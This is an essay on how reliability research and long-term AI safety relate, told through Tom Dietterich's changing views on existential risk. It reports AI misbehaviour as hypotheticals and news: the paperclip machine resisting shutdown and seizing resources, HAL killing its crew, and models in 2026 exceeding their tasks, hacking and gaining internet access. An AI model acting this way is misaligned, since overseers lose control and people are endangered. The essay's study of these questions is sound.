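# Reliability researchers who engaged with long-term AI safety but kept their own framing

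## Two research traditions and the claim that they merged

Reliability research in artificial intelligence (AI) aims to make AI systems behave correctly when inputs, conditions or users differ from what the designers expected. Long-term AI safety deals with the prospect of AI systems that are more capable than humans and that people might fail to control. Reliability research grew up in university computer science and in engineering, while long-term AI safety began among philosophers, a few computer scientists and a few small non-profit institutes. From about 2014, members of the two groups began signing the same letters, taking money from the same funders and speaking at the same workshops. Some later accounts treat the result as a single field called AI safety.

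Those accounts fit some people better than others. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, from 2014 to 2016. He signed the best-known letter of the period and took one of the grants, but he never adopted the funders' reasons for thinking the work mattered. Working out how many others were in his position would require looking at each person's record, because the records differ.

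### What each tradition worried about

A self-driving car whose vision system has learned to sort objects into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and road signs may encounter a mattress in its lane. A standard classifier has no "none of these" option, so it spreads its confidence over the categories it has and may put nearly all of it on a wrong one. The planning software then brakes, swerves or drives on based on that output. The fault lies in the car's model of the world, which has no category for a mattress, and not in its goal. The statistical guarantees behind such a system don't cover the mattress, because they apply only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

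Reliability researchers worked on this kind of failure in several ways. Robust machine learning aims at systems that stay accurate when the data change, or at least flag an input unlike anything in training. In safe reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error under limits on the harm it may do during or after learning. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation its model includes, but the proof does not cover situations the model omits. In April 2014, Dietterich described his part of this work to GiveWell, a charity evaluator then looking into AI risk. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he was studying "competence modeling", which means giving a machine a model of its own abilities so that it can anticipate and avoid situations too complex for it. He also wanted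 public discussion of how to certify systems that keep learning and adapting.

The standard example on the other side comes from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In his example, an AI system far more capable than its overseers runs a factory with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth to paperclip production and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* why correcting the goal is harder than it looks. Even if the system is told to make one million paperclips and then shut down, it can never be completely certain that its count is right, so it has a reason to keep recounting and to seize more resources for the recount. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy stressed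 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the machine might know perfectly well what people want and still pursue its flawed goal.

In both examples, the designers left something out, and a system that stopped and asked a human would do less damage. But better perception makes the mattress problem smaller, while better planning makes the paperclip problem worse, because a stronger planner finds more ways to satisfy the stated goal at the expense of the intended one. A researcher can therefore do excellent work on unfamiliar objects without holding any opinion about the paperclip problem.

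### Three premises that come apart

The case for treating long-term AI safety as urgent rests on three claims: that very capable AI is coming, that it could escape human control with catastrophic results, and that this danger deserves priority over nearer harms. The worst result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often make the three claims together, but it is possible to reject any one of them and keep the others.

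The most familiar doubts are about probability. Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google and Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. The machine-learning professor David Krueger recalls the remark in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), his memoir of arguing about extinction risk. Ng's objection is that dangerous AI is far off, and it does not address whether people could control such a system if one arrived. Eric Horvitz, then head of a Microsoft research laboratory, was also doubtful, but he said in a radio interview that even with a low chance of such scenarios "it's worth investing time and effort to be proactive". The interview is quoted in Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex.

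Others expect machines to become very capable but do not expect humans to lose control of them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that the "singularity", the point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast to follow, would arrive in 2045. Burden and colleagues describe him as far more optimistic than his predecessors about human control of human-level AI. Eric Drexler made a more technical case for a similar position. In 2019 he proposed that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task and resources, and argued that this would be safer than a single general agent.

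Some people dispute the priority claim. A 2016 White House report, excerpted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), granted that harmful superintelligence might one day become possible and that prudence called for some attention to it, but concluded that "these concerns should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". It held that the best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks was to work on present security, privacy and safety problems. Someone who takes that view will fund or do much the same research as someone who fears extinction, or someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and simply wants cars to detect obstacles such as mattresses. Their publications may look alike, so readers can distinguish them only by the reasons they give.

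### The merger claim and who has made it

The merger claim is that reliability research and long-term AI safety became one field in the second half of the 2010s. This claim is so broad that almost any joint event supports it. It becomes testable when divided into separate claims about each thing the two groups supposedly shared.

The two traditions might have shared technical problems, institutions or reasons. If they shared technical problems, they should have common problem definitions and benchmarks, and one group should use methods the other invented. If they shared institutions, the same names should turn up on grant lists, workshop programmes and open letters. If they shared reasons, reliability researchers should cite the three premises in their own papers and interviews to explain why their work matters. Sharing at one level does not imply sharing at the next, since two people can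 prove theorems about the same problem, with money from the same donor, and disagree completely about why the problem matters.

The earliest full account of the merger comes from one of the parties. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit founded to reduce existential risks, gathered about 80 researchers and other experts in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and produced an open letter there. Conn (2015) wrote in FLI's *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". This is a fair claim about institutions, but it is easily mistaken for a claim about what researchers believed.

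*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces a line of descent from Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 paper that it says "operationalized" their concerns. The 2016 paper listed five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well by exploiting flaws in its own reward), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. The last is the technical name for the mattress problem. Reliability researchers did not inherit it from worries about superintelligence. Dietterich described a closely related problem to GiveWell, as part of his ordinary research, two years before the paper appeared. The 2016 list is good evidence that the two traditions shared problems, but it doesn't establish where those problems came from.

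The testimony that counts most against shared reasons comes from people who would have liked the merger to be real. Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. If they were right, a reliability researcher could have adopted any agenda of the time without facing the three premises. Krueger later offered an explanation in *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, where he writes that people took up the term "AI safety" around 2015 in what he sees as an effort to make work on extinction risk respectable, by widening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. In a later part of *Diary of a Doomer*, he calls the version that reached mainstream AI researchers "sanitized". These are one campaigner's recollections, written years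 afterwards, and he may be reading too much strategy into a loose choice of words. But his report that wide agreement was absent still carries some weight, because he had a strong motive to claim the opposite.

As late as August 2020, Francis Rhys Ward, an outside observer, still saw two groups. He had worked in a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems and was about to begin a doctorate in London. His paper *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes safety engineers, who set requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them, and a separate "longtermist" community concerned with smarter-than-human AI. Ward wrote it to persuade the two to integrate, which suggests that they had not yet done so.

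### Dietterich's signature as evidence

The 2015 letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Its value as evidence of expert concern came from who signed it. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, introduced Dietterich as president of AAAI in the same paragraph as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter* page lists him second among the "Prominent Signatories", directly after Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had been warning publicly about loss of control. Neither page attributes to Dietterich a belief he did not hold, but a reader could understandably infer one from the names listed near his.

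Open Philanthropy was more careful. Its staff counted the letter, with its highly credentialed signers, among the considerations that made the risk plausible. They admitted they were unsure whether the signers meant to endorse research on loss of control, but argued that the letter supported concern either way. If the signers did mean it, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they did not, signing without a disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, and that neglect was also a reason for concern. This argument leaves out signers who had thought about the matter, remained unpersuaded, and wanted reliability research for other reasons. Open Philanthropy had good grounds to consider that case, because its own list of sources includes the April 2014 conversation in which Dietterich said he saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely, though he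 did not rule it out.

Alexander's May 2015 post used a stricter standard. It listed prominent AI researchers who took the subject seriously, in reply to journalists who had written that real AI researchers did not share the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. To qualify, a person needed a strong record in AI and "multiple strong statements" about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. Alexander listed ten contemporary researchers, including Russell and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, but not Dietterich. He also listed the pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Requiring statements kept him from mistaking signatures for beliefs, although he did cite Legg's signing of the FLI letter as supporting detail.

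His "and/or" also groups together people with opposed attitudes. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass humans by 2050, but he welcomed them as humanity's heirs rather than warning against them. Alexander also argued that there was no real controversy, because sceptics and believers both thought that a few bright people should start on preliminary work and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the best-known sceptic, did say that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for thought and precautions. But this is agreement only about a modest course of action. Alexander himself conceded "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act", and those are differences over the priority premise.

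### The 2008–09 panel

Computer scientists had met to discuss these questions well before Puerto Rico. As president of AAAI in 2008, Horvitz convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. He felt that the society would have to make some assessment sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" (Deccan Herald, *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*). AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Dietterich, Ng and the theorist David McAllester. Nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

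The panel worked in three groups, on long-term control, shorter-term challenges, and ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about a singularity, large-scale loss of control, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems at growing speed. Members suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and focusing on nearer problems, such as privacy, malicious software that learns, and the handover between automated systems and people. But in the same passage the co-chairs reported a shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some members also wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could be studied.

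In 2009 a panel of leading researchers doubted both that an intelligence explosion was coming and that people would lose control of intelligent systems. They put nearer problems first but still recommended reliability research. This was more than five years before FLI's funding and its 2015 letter, so later enthusiasm for robustness is hard to explain as a conversion to long-term concerns. FLI nevertheless cited the panel as a forerunner in 2015, without mentioning its scepticism.

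Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traced Stanford's century-long study of AI and society back to the meeting. Dietterich told GiveWell that the meeting had been interesting but had produced few concrete results. It also did not settle the argument among its members. Fifteen years later, three of them (Horvitz, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone) wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) with Vincent Conitzer. The paper described a "growing divide in the field" between short-term and long-term concerns and urged their colleagues to attend to both.

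### How to weigh the record

McAllester, Ng and Dietterich all attended the Asilomar meeting, but membership of the panel is weak evidence of what each of them thought. McAllester chaired its group on control, whose discussions ended in scepticism. Yet Alexander quotes press reports in which McAllester says that machines that redesign themselves are inevitable and calls the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

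A person's own words are therefore the best evidence of what they believe, but they need a date because people change their minds. A paper under the person's own name is stronger evidence than an interviewer's summary, such as GiveWell's notes, and a summary is stronger than a colleague's memory of the person's past views. Signing a letter comes next, though it commits the signer only to the letter's text, not to anything the organisers or newspapers added. Attending a workshop is weaker evidence still, since people go to argue, to recruit students or because a friend invited them. A grant is better evidence of the funder's hopes than of the recipient's beliefs, unless the recipient's own abstract states those beliefs.

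A researcher's silence does not prove agreement or disagreement. Dietterich's absence from Alexander's list does not make him a sceptic, and someone whose name is missing from a later statement may have objected to the wording, may never have seen the request, or may not sign statements at all.

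## Tom Dietterich on existential risk, 2014 to 2026

The notes of Dietterich's April 2014 conversation with GiveWell give his arguments in GiveWell's wording. He did not rule out runaway self-improvement, but he doubted it for an engineering reason. A machine that learns from experience has to store what it learns, and eventually it runs out of room. His example was CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on in the 2000s with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CALO could run for about a week before it filled its disks. Several members of the project later developed Siri for Apple, and Siri plainly posed no danger of runaway growth. A machine that ran for years would need some way of forgetting, and hardly anyone was working on that.

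This argument explains why a single machine of that period could not keep learning indefinitely. It has less force against an intelligence explosion, because each new machine can start with a larger, empty disk. Dietterich also presented forgetting as a neglected research problem, so it may well have a solution.

He also doubted that anyone would pay for general-purpose AI. He told GiveWell that most AI researchers thought it possible to build a machine with many of a person's abilities to perceive, learn and decide. But he thought the money lay in automating what machines do better than people, and he saw much less incentive to automate what people already do well. This forecast about investment was wrong. OpenAI launched at the end of the following year with general AI as its declared goal, and the largest technology companies later spent heavily on the same goal.

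Dietterich was more worried about crime. He thought malware might learn to imitate the users of a banking website, bots might spread false news to start a panic and move share prices, and automated insider trading was perhaps already happening. He doubted that AI researchers could see much further ahead than this. The developers of jet propulsion, he said, may not have been the right people to judge whether it would break the land speed record or power bombers, and AI researchers may be no better placed to judge the safety of AI.

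### Four steps to an intelligence explosion

The following year he set out in detail what an intelligence explosion would require. The website Edge had asked a large group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think, and Dietterich (2015) answered with *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. He first criticized the "explosion" metaphor, which is borrowed from nuclear physics. It suggests that AI researchers are accumulating a substance, which he called "Smartonium", and that enough of it in one place will set off a chain reaction. He argued that connecting AI algorithms to one another sets off no such reaction. In his view, an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident, because it would require a very specific kind of system that could repeatedly carry out four steps.

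Such a system would have to run experiments on the world to get beyond what people already know. Most sciences advance through evidence, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider. Philosophers who write about AI tend to picture a mind that advances by pure thought, which Dietterich allowed can work in mathematics and parts of physics. He considered it clearly feasible for AI to run experiments and noted that some automated scientists already existed.

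The experiments would then have to uncover "simplifying structures", and Dietterich is sceptical of this for mathematical reasons. Most interesting reasoning problems, such as finding the best strategy in a game or the structure of a molecule, are NP-hard. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that any method of solving such problems exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, at least in the worst cases. Suppose a design involves *n* yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best combination is to try them all. There are 2ⁿ combinations, about a billion for 30 choices and about a billion billion for 60. A computer that is twice as fast can handle one more choice in the same time. If a machine designed a successor a thousand times faster than itself, the successor could handle only about ten more choices, and each further thousandfold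 speedup would add only about another ten.

Structure in the problem can greatly reduce the number of combinations a program has to check. If the 60 choices form a chain, so that each one interacts only with its neighbours, a program can work along the chain and compare four combinations at each of the 59 links, or 236 in all. Progress in algorithms generally comes from finding shortcuts like this. Dietterich argues that an intelligence explosion would need new shortcuts again and again, unless the accepted view of computational complexity is wrong.

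The system would also have to turn its discoveries into new algorithms and computing devices, which Dietterich thought was feasible as well. Researchers had demonstrated automated algorithm design several times, and he expected synthetic biology and 3D printing to make automated hardware design easier.

Finally, the system would have to give its creations autonomy and resources, so that they could run experiments, find structures and build more powerful "offspring". "I know of no system that has done this," he wrote. He considered only this step, "reproduction with autonomy", dangerous. Experiments, discoveries and designs add to what people know and can build, but they don't start a chain reaction until someone or something runs the new designs and leaves them free to repeat the process. Nearly all the offspring would fail, as nearly all new devices do at first. But given enough reproduction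 with variation, he conceded, "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

Dietterich thought the best place to interrupt the process was the step at which people give a system autonomy and resources. He didn't count on the shortcuts running out, because few computer scientists would say that their research has reached its limits. Governments could regulate automated design, as some people had proposed for synthetic biology, but he thought such rules would be hard to enforce. To the objection that a "devious" system might talk people into giving it more autonomy and resources, he answered that this makes great science fiction but that "in practice it is easy to limit the resources" a new system may use, as engineers do every day when they test new devices and algorithms.

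Limits may be "easy" to impose on a device at a test bench, which has no plans and gains nothing by escaping, but the system that worried Bostrom makes plans and gains from extra resources, so it has a reason to look for gaps in the limits. Dietterich also rejected regulation of automated design because it would be hard to enforce, but he did not explain why a limit on autonomy would be easier to enforce among companies and governments that hope to profit from autonomous systems. Bostrom could have accepted Dietterich's closing rule, that people must not grant autonomy to systems they neither understand nor control, but the two differed over how hard it would be to keep.

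Michael Littman, a machine-learning professor at Brown University, also reasoned from complexity that winter. In *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, Polhemus (2015) summarises an article in which Littman tested "runaway intelligence" against Moore's law and the hardness of the problems that human intelligence deals with. Littman concluded that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people is "purely science fiction". Dietterich started from much the same premise but arrived at an outcome he could not rule out and wanted to prevent.

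### One article in two versions

He took a different tone with the general public. In late January 2015, during AAAI's winter meeting in Austin, he and Eric Horvitz published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a short article for readers who had been hearing famous people warn about AI. They opened with route planners, phones and hospital software, then turned to the fear of superintelligent machines and remarked that new technologies naturally "generate new anxieties".

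They then discussed three risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and what they called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine carries out an order too literally. In their example, someone tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 300 miles per hour and runs over pedestrians. They treated out-of-control superintelligence as another case of people failing to instruct a machine correctly, which they said was not a new problem. Their remedy was a system that works out what people intend, monitors itself for abnormal behaviour, and knows when to stop and "ask for directions". They wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

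That sentence annoyed a reader on LessWrong, the forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reader quoted the passage in a post now titled *(misleading title removed)* and saw a contradiction in it. Dietterich and Horvitz treated literal-minded machines as a familiar problem, yet their solution called for common sense and reliable self-monitoring, which the critic thought were both "hopelessly beyond the current state of the art". The critic also thought they ignored the idea that superintelligence makes control harder in kind and not merely in degree. The critic suspected the unstated reason was that they did not really believe in superintelligence and pictured an endless series of slightly better Siris.

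Others on the forum defended Dietterich and Horvitz. A user called jsteinhardt complained that the excerpt stopped mid-paragraph and gave an impression that was hard to reconcile with "my previous knowledge of Tom and Eric". In the missing sentences, the two said that much work remained on the risks of relying on AI, and asked governments and philanthropists to fund it. The critic restored the sentences and gave up the title, but still thought it fair to quote the science-fiction line, since Dietterich and Horvitz had written it. Another commenter pointed out that theirs were the second and third names on the FLI letter, and read the article as a message to the public not to panic and to fund safety research. The critic answered that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence.

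The guess about Dietterich's private beliefs was poor, because both the GiveWell notes and the Edge essay show him leaving the possibility open. The complaint about the argument was better. A machine that works out what people intend has solved the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem only if it also acts on those intentions, a point Open Philanthropy made later the same year. Dietterich and Horvitz did say that an AI system should always be open to feedback, which would help, but they did not consider a system that has a reason to avoid feedback. They wanted more safety research, as their defenders said, but they still gave a thin answer to the argument about superintelligence.

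Two months later, Dietterich repeated the science-fiction line in his own name in an Oregon State University press release dated 24 March, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015). He welcomed Elon Musk's $10 million gift to FLI and the "long-overdue attention" to the risks of AI, but described machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people as more science fiction than scientific fact. He said the biggest risk was that the complex algorithms behind self-driving cars, rescue robots and weapons "may not always work", so people should build systems that still function safely when their AI components make errors. He expected the most imminent malicious threat to come from people using AI to attack other computers.

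The AI that Dietterich dismissed in March was self-aware and wished to exterminate, like a film villain. Bostrom's paperclip machine has neither trait and is dangerous because it is competent at the wrong task. Dietterich was therefore dismissing an easier target than the one he had taken apart in the Edge essay, and the press release gives little evidence of his opinion of the harder one. Neither does a remark he made live on American public radio that July, when the host asked him to imagine that AI one day ran the world. According to Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015), he broke in with "We will not let AI run the world", which was probably part prediction and part resolution.

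*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, published a revised version of the January article in October 2015. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) replaced the science-fiction line with a technical objection. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity sets on learning and reasoning. They admitted that nobody had formally explored the possibility in depth, and added that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

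This is the Edge argument in one sentence, and there are two replies to it. First, the results about NP-hard problems concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while engineers and animals need only answers that are good enough for the cases they meet. Second, human scientists work under the same limits. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to think that machines will stop improving near the human level, even if it is a good reason to doubt that their growth could accelerate without end. The concession about jumps matters because the worry about losing control requires only one jump large enough to take a system beyond its overseers.

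The October article also describes how disaster could happen without superintelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined an autonomous system with access to machines that synthesise biologically active molecules, to a large part of the world's financial markets, or to major weapons systems. Without careful oversight and failsafe mechanisms, they wrote, it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". As in the last step of the Edge essay, the danger comes from what people hand over, but here a single grant of power is enough, without offspring or a chain reaction.

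They also changed their advice to colleagues, writing that computer scientists must continue to investigate how people might lose control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judge the risks to be "very small and far in the future". A later sentence begins "More importantly" and turns to nearer risks, which now numbered five. The two new ones were the handover of control between people and machines, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot without clearly understanding the situation, and the effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth. They still presented out-of-control superintelligence as a variation on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, but changed the car's speed to a more plausible 125 miles per hour. Near the end, they called for deeper study of whether superintelligence could lead to even temporary losses of control, and for new safety practices if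 the risk proved significant.

Both versions give loss of control lower priority than other concerns, but only the October version treats it as a research topic. In January, Dietterich and Horvitz mentioned it mainly to reassure people. They did not explain the change. Dietterich had still been using the science-fiction phrase in March, so the change may reflect a more technical readership, Horvitz's influence on the draft, or further thought. Horvitz had already said, in the radio interview quoted in the previous section, that even a low chance of such outcomes justified some effort. Because the two wrote it jointly, the October version doesn't establish that Dietterich himself changed his mind.

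### From HAL to the letters of 2023

Neumann (2019), in *AI Profiles*, asked Dietterich for his favourite film or book about AI. He chose *2001: A Space Odyssey* because he thought it depicts "most accurately how AI could lead to bad outcomes". He said that HAL, the computer that runs the film's spaceship, does not "go rogue" but kills the crew as a side effect of creatively achieving the objective its makers programmed.

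This has the same structure as the paperclip example, but on the scale of one ship. So by 2019 at the latest, Dietterich accepted that a capable machine pursuing the wrong objective could kill people without malice or malfunction. Elsewhere in the interview, he listed correctly expressing users' preferences in a learning system's reward functions among the ordinary difficulties of deploying AI. He did not mention human extinction. Someone can hold his view of HAL and still think that such accidents will stay local and that engineers will learn from them. To conclude that such a system could end civilisation, they would also have to believe that it could keep everyone from stopping it, and Dietterich had argued in 2015 that people could prevent that by limiting its resources.

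Dietterich criticized the talk of existential risk most sharply after two public letters in 2023. In March, FLI called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That July, AIhub (2023) published *AI risks, pause letters and the ensuing discourse*, a conversation among six researchers. When Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at Bristol, asked about the talk of existential threats, Dietterich agreed with critics such as the linguist Emily Bender that it was "a distraction and a diversion from thinking about the more immediate threats".

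He also thought existential threats were very hard to assess. Climate change and synthetic biology might be existential too, and he did not know which was more likely. From working with ecologists, he knew every species goes extinct "with probability one", so the only question was when. He wanted the field to think about the dangers the new language models had already created, above all deepfakes and attacks that manipulate people instead of computers. Criminals had convinced a woman he knew that they had kidnapped her daughter. They let her speak to a synthetic imitation of her daughter's voice, and she took about an hour to discover the fraud. Dietterich did not consider such threats existential, but he was "just stunned" that he had not seen them coming.

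The two objections are hard to reconcile. If nobody can say which existential threat is more likely, nobody can say extinction by AI is unlikely enough to count as a distraction. Dietterich could reply that attention should go to problems people know how to address, and in 2023 people knew more about how to counter voice fraud than a superintelligence. That would be a respectable reason for putting nearer harms first, though it leaves the size of the larger risk unknown. His surprise about deepfakes also gives him some reason to distrust his sense of which other consequences are remote, since he was a leading expert and failed to foresee an obvious consequence of a technology in his own field. He had told GiveWell much the same about AI researchers in general nine years earlier.

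Later in the conversation, he said both letters came from organisations funded mainly by donations from people worried about existential threats, and were "exactly like fundraising letters that I get from politicians". He divided the people behind the letters into three groups. FLI had an interest in raising money. People at companies like OpenAI, whom he said he did not know personally, had an incentive to encourage rules that would keep out competitors, as many critics had pointed out. He thought Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others were "genuinely concerned", and that the other two groups might be exploiting them.

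An organisation can raise money by telling the truth, so none of this bears on whether the letters were right. Dietterich had held an FLI grant himself, which put him in an odd position to raise the matter but may also have given him a clearer view of how such organisations work. His remark about Hinton and Bengio is more informative, because it shows that he did not attribute all belief in existential risk to self-interest. Another participant, Sanmay Das of George Mason University, responded differently to the same signatories. He also did not regard AI as an existential risk on the scale of nuclear war or climate change, but he said that he questioned himself when people he greatly respected signed such statements. Dietterich voiced no such doubts in the conversation.

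### The survey he declined

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey of 2,778 respondents by AI Impacts, a research organisation partly funded by effective altruists, who have long treated AI as an existential threat. At least half of the respondents put the probability of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent or more. Dietterich had been invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

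His main complaint was that some questions told respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. He noted that not every AI researcher takes this for granted, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The complaint does not apply to the 5 per cent figure, which came from a question about future advances in AI that made no such assumption. A conditional question is also a normal way to separate two uncertainties, and the survey asked separately when such machines would arrive. The combined forecast gave them an even chance of arriving by 2047, provided that science continued without disruption. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, defended it on the narrower grounds that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey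 should ask them.

Dietterich's second, more fundamental complaint was that most respondents were probably not carrying out a careful risk analysis, and that nobody had asked them to support their predictions. He objected to a focus on how much people should worry, and wanted policies that reduce the relevant risks. He proposed that funders pay for research "to carefully assess each risk and benefit". This is much closer to the October 2015 article, which called for studying loss of control and acting if the risk proved significant, than to calling the subject a distraction. A careful analysis of each risk would have to include extinction, even if only to give reasons for dismissing it.

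From 2024 on, he also advised an international project, chaired by Bengio, that aimed to produce an assessment of this sort. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) lists him as a senior adviser, as do the two full editions, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The advisers to the full editions included Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has argued at length against forecasts of AI catastrophe. Because the advisers' views differed so widely, Dietterich's role shows only that he was willing to help with a broad review of the evidence, not whether he still held in 2026 the opinions he had expressed in January 2024.

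### His argument and the AI of 2026

In the Edge essay, Dietterich took some comfort that people used almost no AI systems to design algorithms or computing devices. They used them for logistics, planning and medical diagnosis, and such systems posed "no chain reaction risk". That reassurance no longer holds. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated in a post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks.

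His requirement that the system run experiments has also turned out to be less of a constraint than the example of the Large Hadron Collider suggests. In AI research, the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion, a person or an AI system can often test a change to a learning algorithm on a computer, without waiting for cells and patients as drug researchers must. These experiments still take time and a great deal of computing power.

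The complexity objection has held up better as theory than as a prediction. METR measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. This doesn't refute Dietterich, because companies have put large amounts of money and chips into the effort, human researchers still direct much of it, and no theorem about NP-hard problems rules out fast progress over a few years. But the trend does show that complexity has not stopped machines from doing long stretches of skilled work, the level at which questions of control become practical. Complexity may still limit how far self-improvement can go.

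Dietterich was right to single out autonomy. AI systems now help to run experiments, find shortcuts and write algorithms, and at Anthropic they do so under human supervision. An AI system that commissioned its own successor and gave it resources without asking anyone would be new, and Dietterich explains clearly in his essay why that would matter more than another rise in test scores. He was also right that such a system would not arise by accident. That sounded more reassuring in 2015 than it does now, because several companies are deliberately automating AI research.

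Dietterich's claim that limits on resources are easy to impose has aged worst. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, reports that in July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks. Three of Anthropic's models had engaged in hacking. OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) how one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet, after which the company paused training of its most capable models. None of these systems produced offspring, so the incidents are not examples of the step that Dietterich feared. They do test his claim about limits, because the limits failed even for engineers at two of the best-equipped AI companies in the world.

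His warnings about crime and cyberattacks need no revision. Veiga reports that in 2025 hackers, very probably from a group sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. Amodei's forecast may prove wrong, but Dietterich's confidence in 2015 depended on his belief that people could easily limit the autonomy and resources given to AI. If those limits are in fact hard to maintain, his essay gives stronger grounds for concern than he drew from it.

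## Dietterich's research on unfamiliar inputs and reliable organisations

While Dietterich argued in public about superintelligence, his research dealt with a narrower problem. He wanted an AI system to recognise when it had encountered something its designers hadn't accounted for, and then to do something safe. An FLI grant paid for part of this work. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote several of the papers. He was then a student at Berkeley and later became director of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. Dietterich and Hendrycks had different reasons for working on the same technical problem, and their papers let readers compare what each did with it.

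### Known and unknown unknowns

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the published version of Dietterich's February 2016 presidential address to AAAI, divides the history of AI into three periods. Until the mid-1980s, researchers worked on "known knowns" such as chess, where a program has the complete rules and the only uncertainty comes from limited search. From about 1980 they also worked on "known unknowns". A diagnostic program, for example, cannot observe a disease directly, but it can represent the disease as a variable and calculate its probability from the symptoms. Dietterich argued that AI had now entered a period of "unknown unknowns", by which he meant aspects of the world that a system's model does not represent at all.

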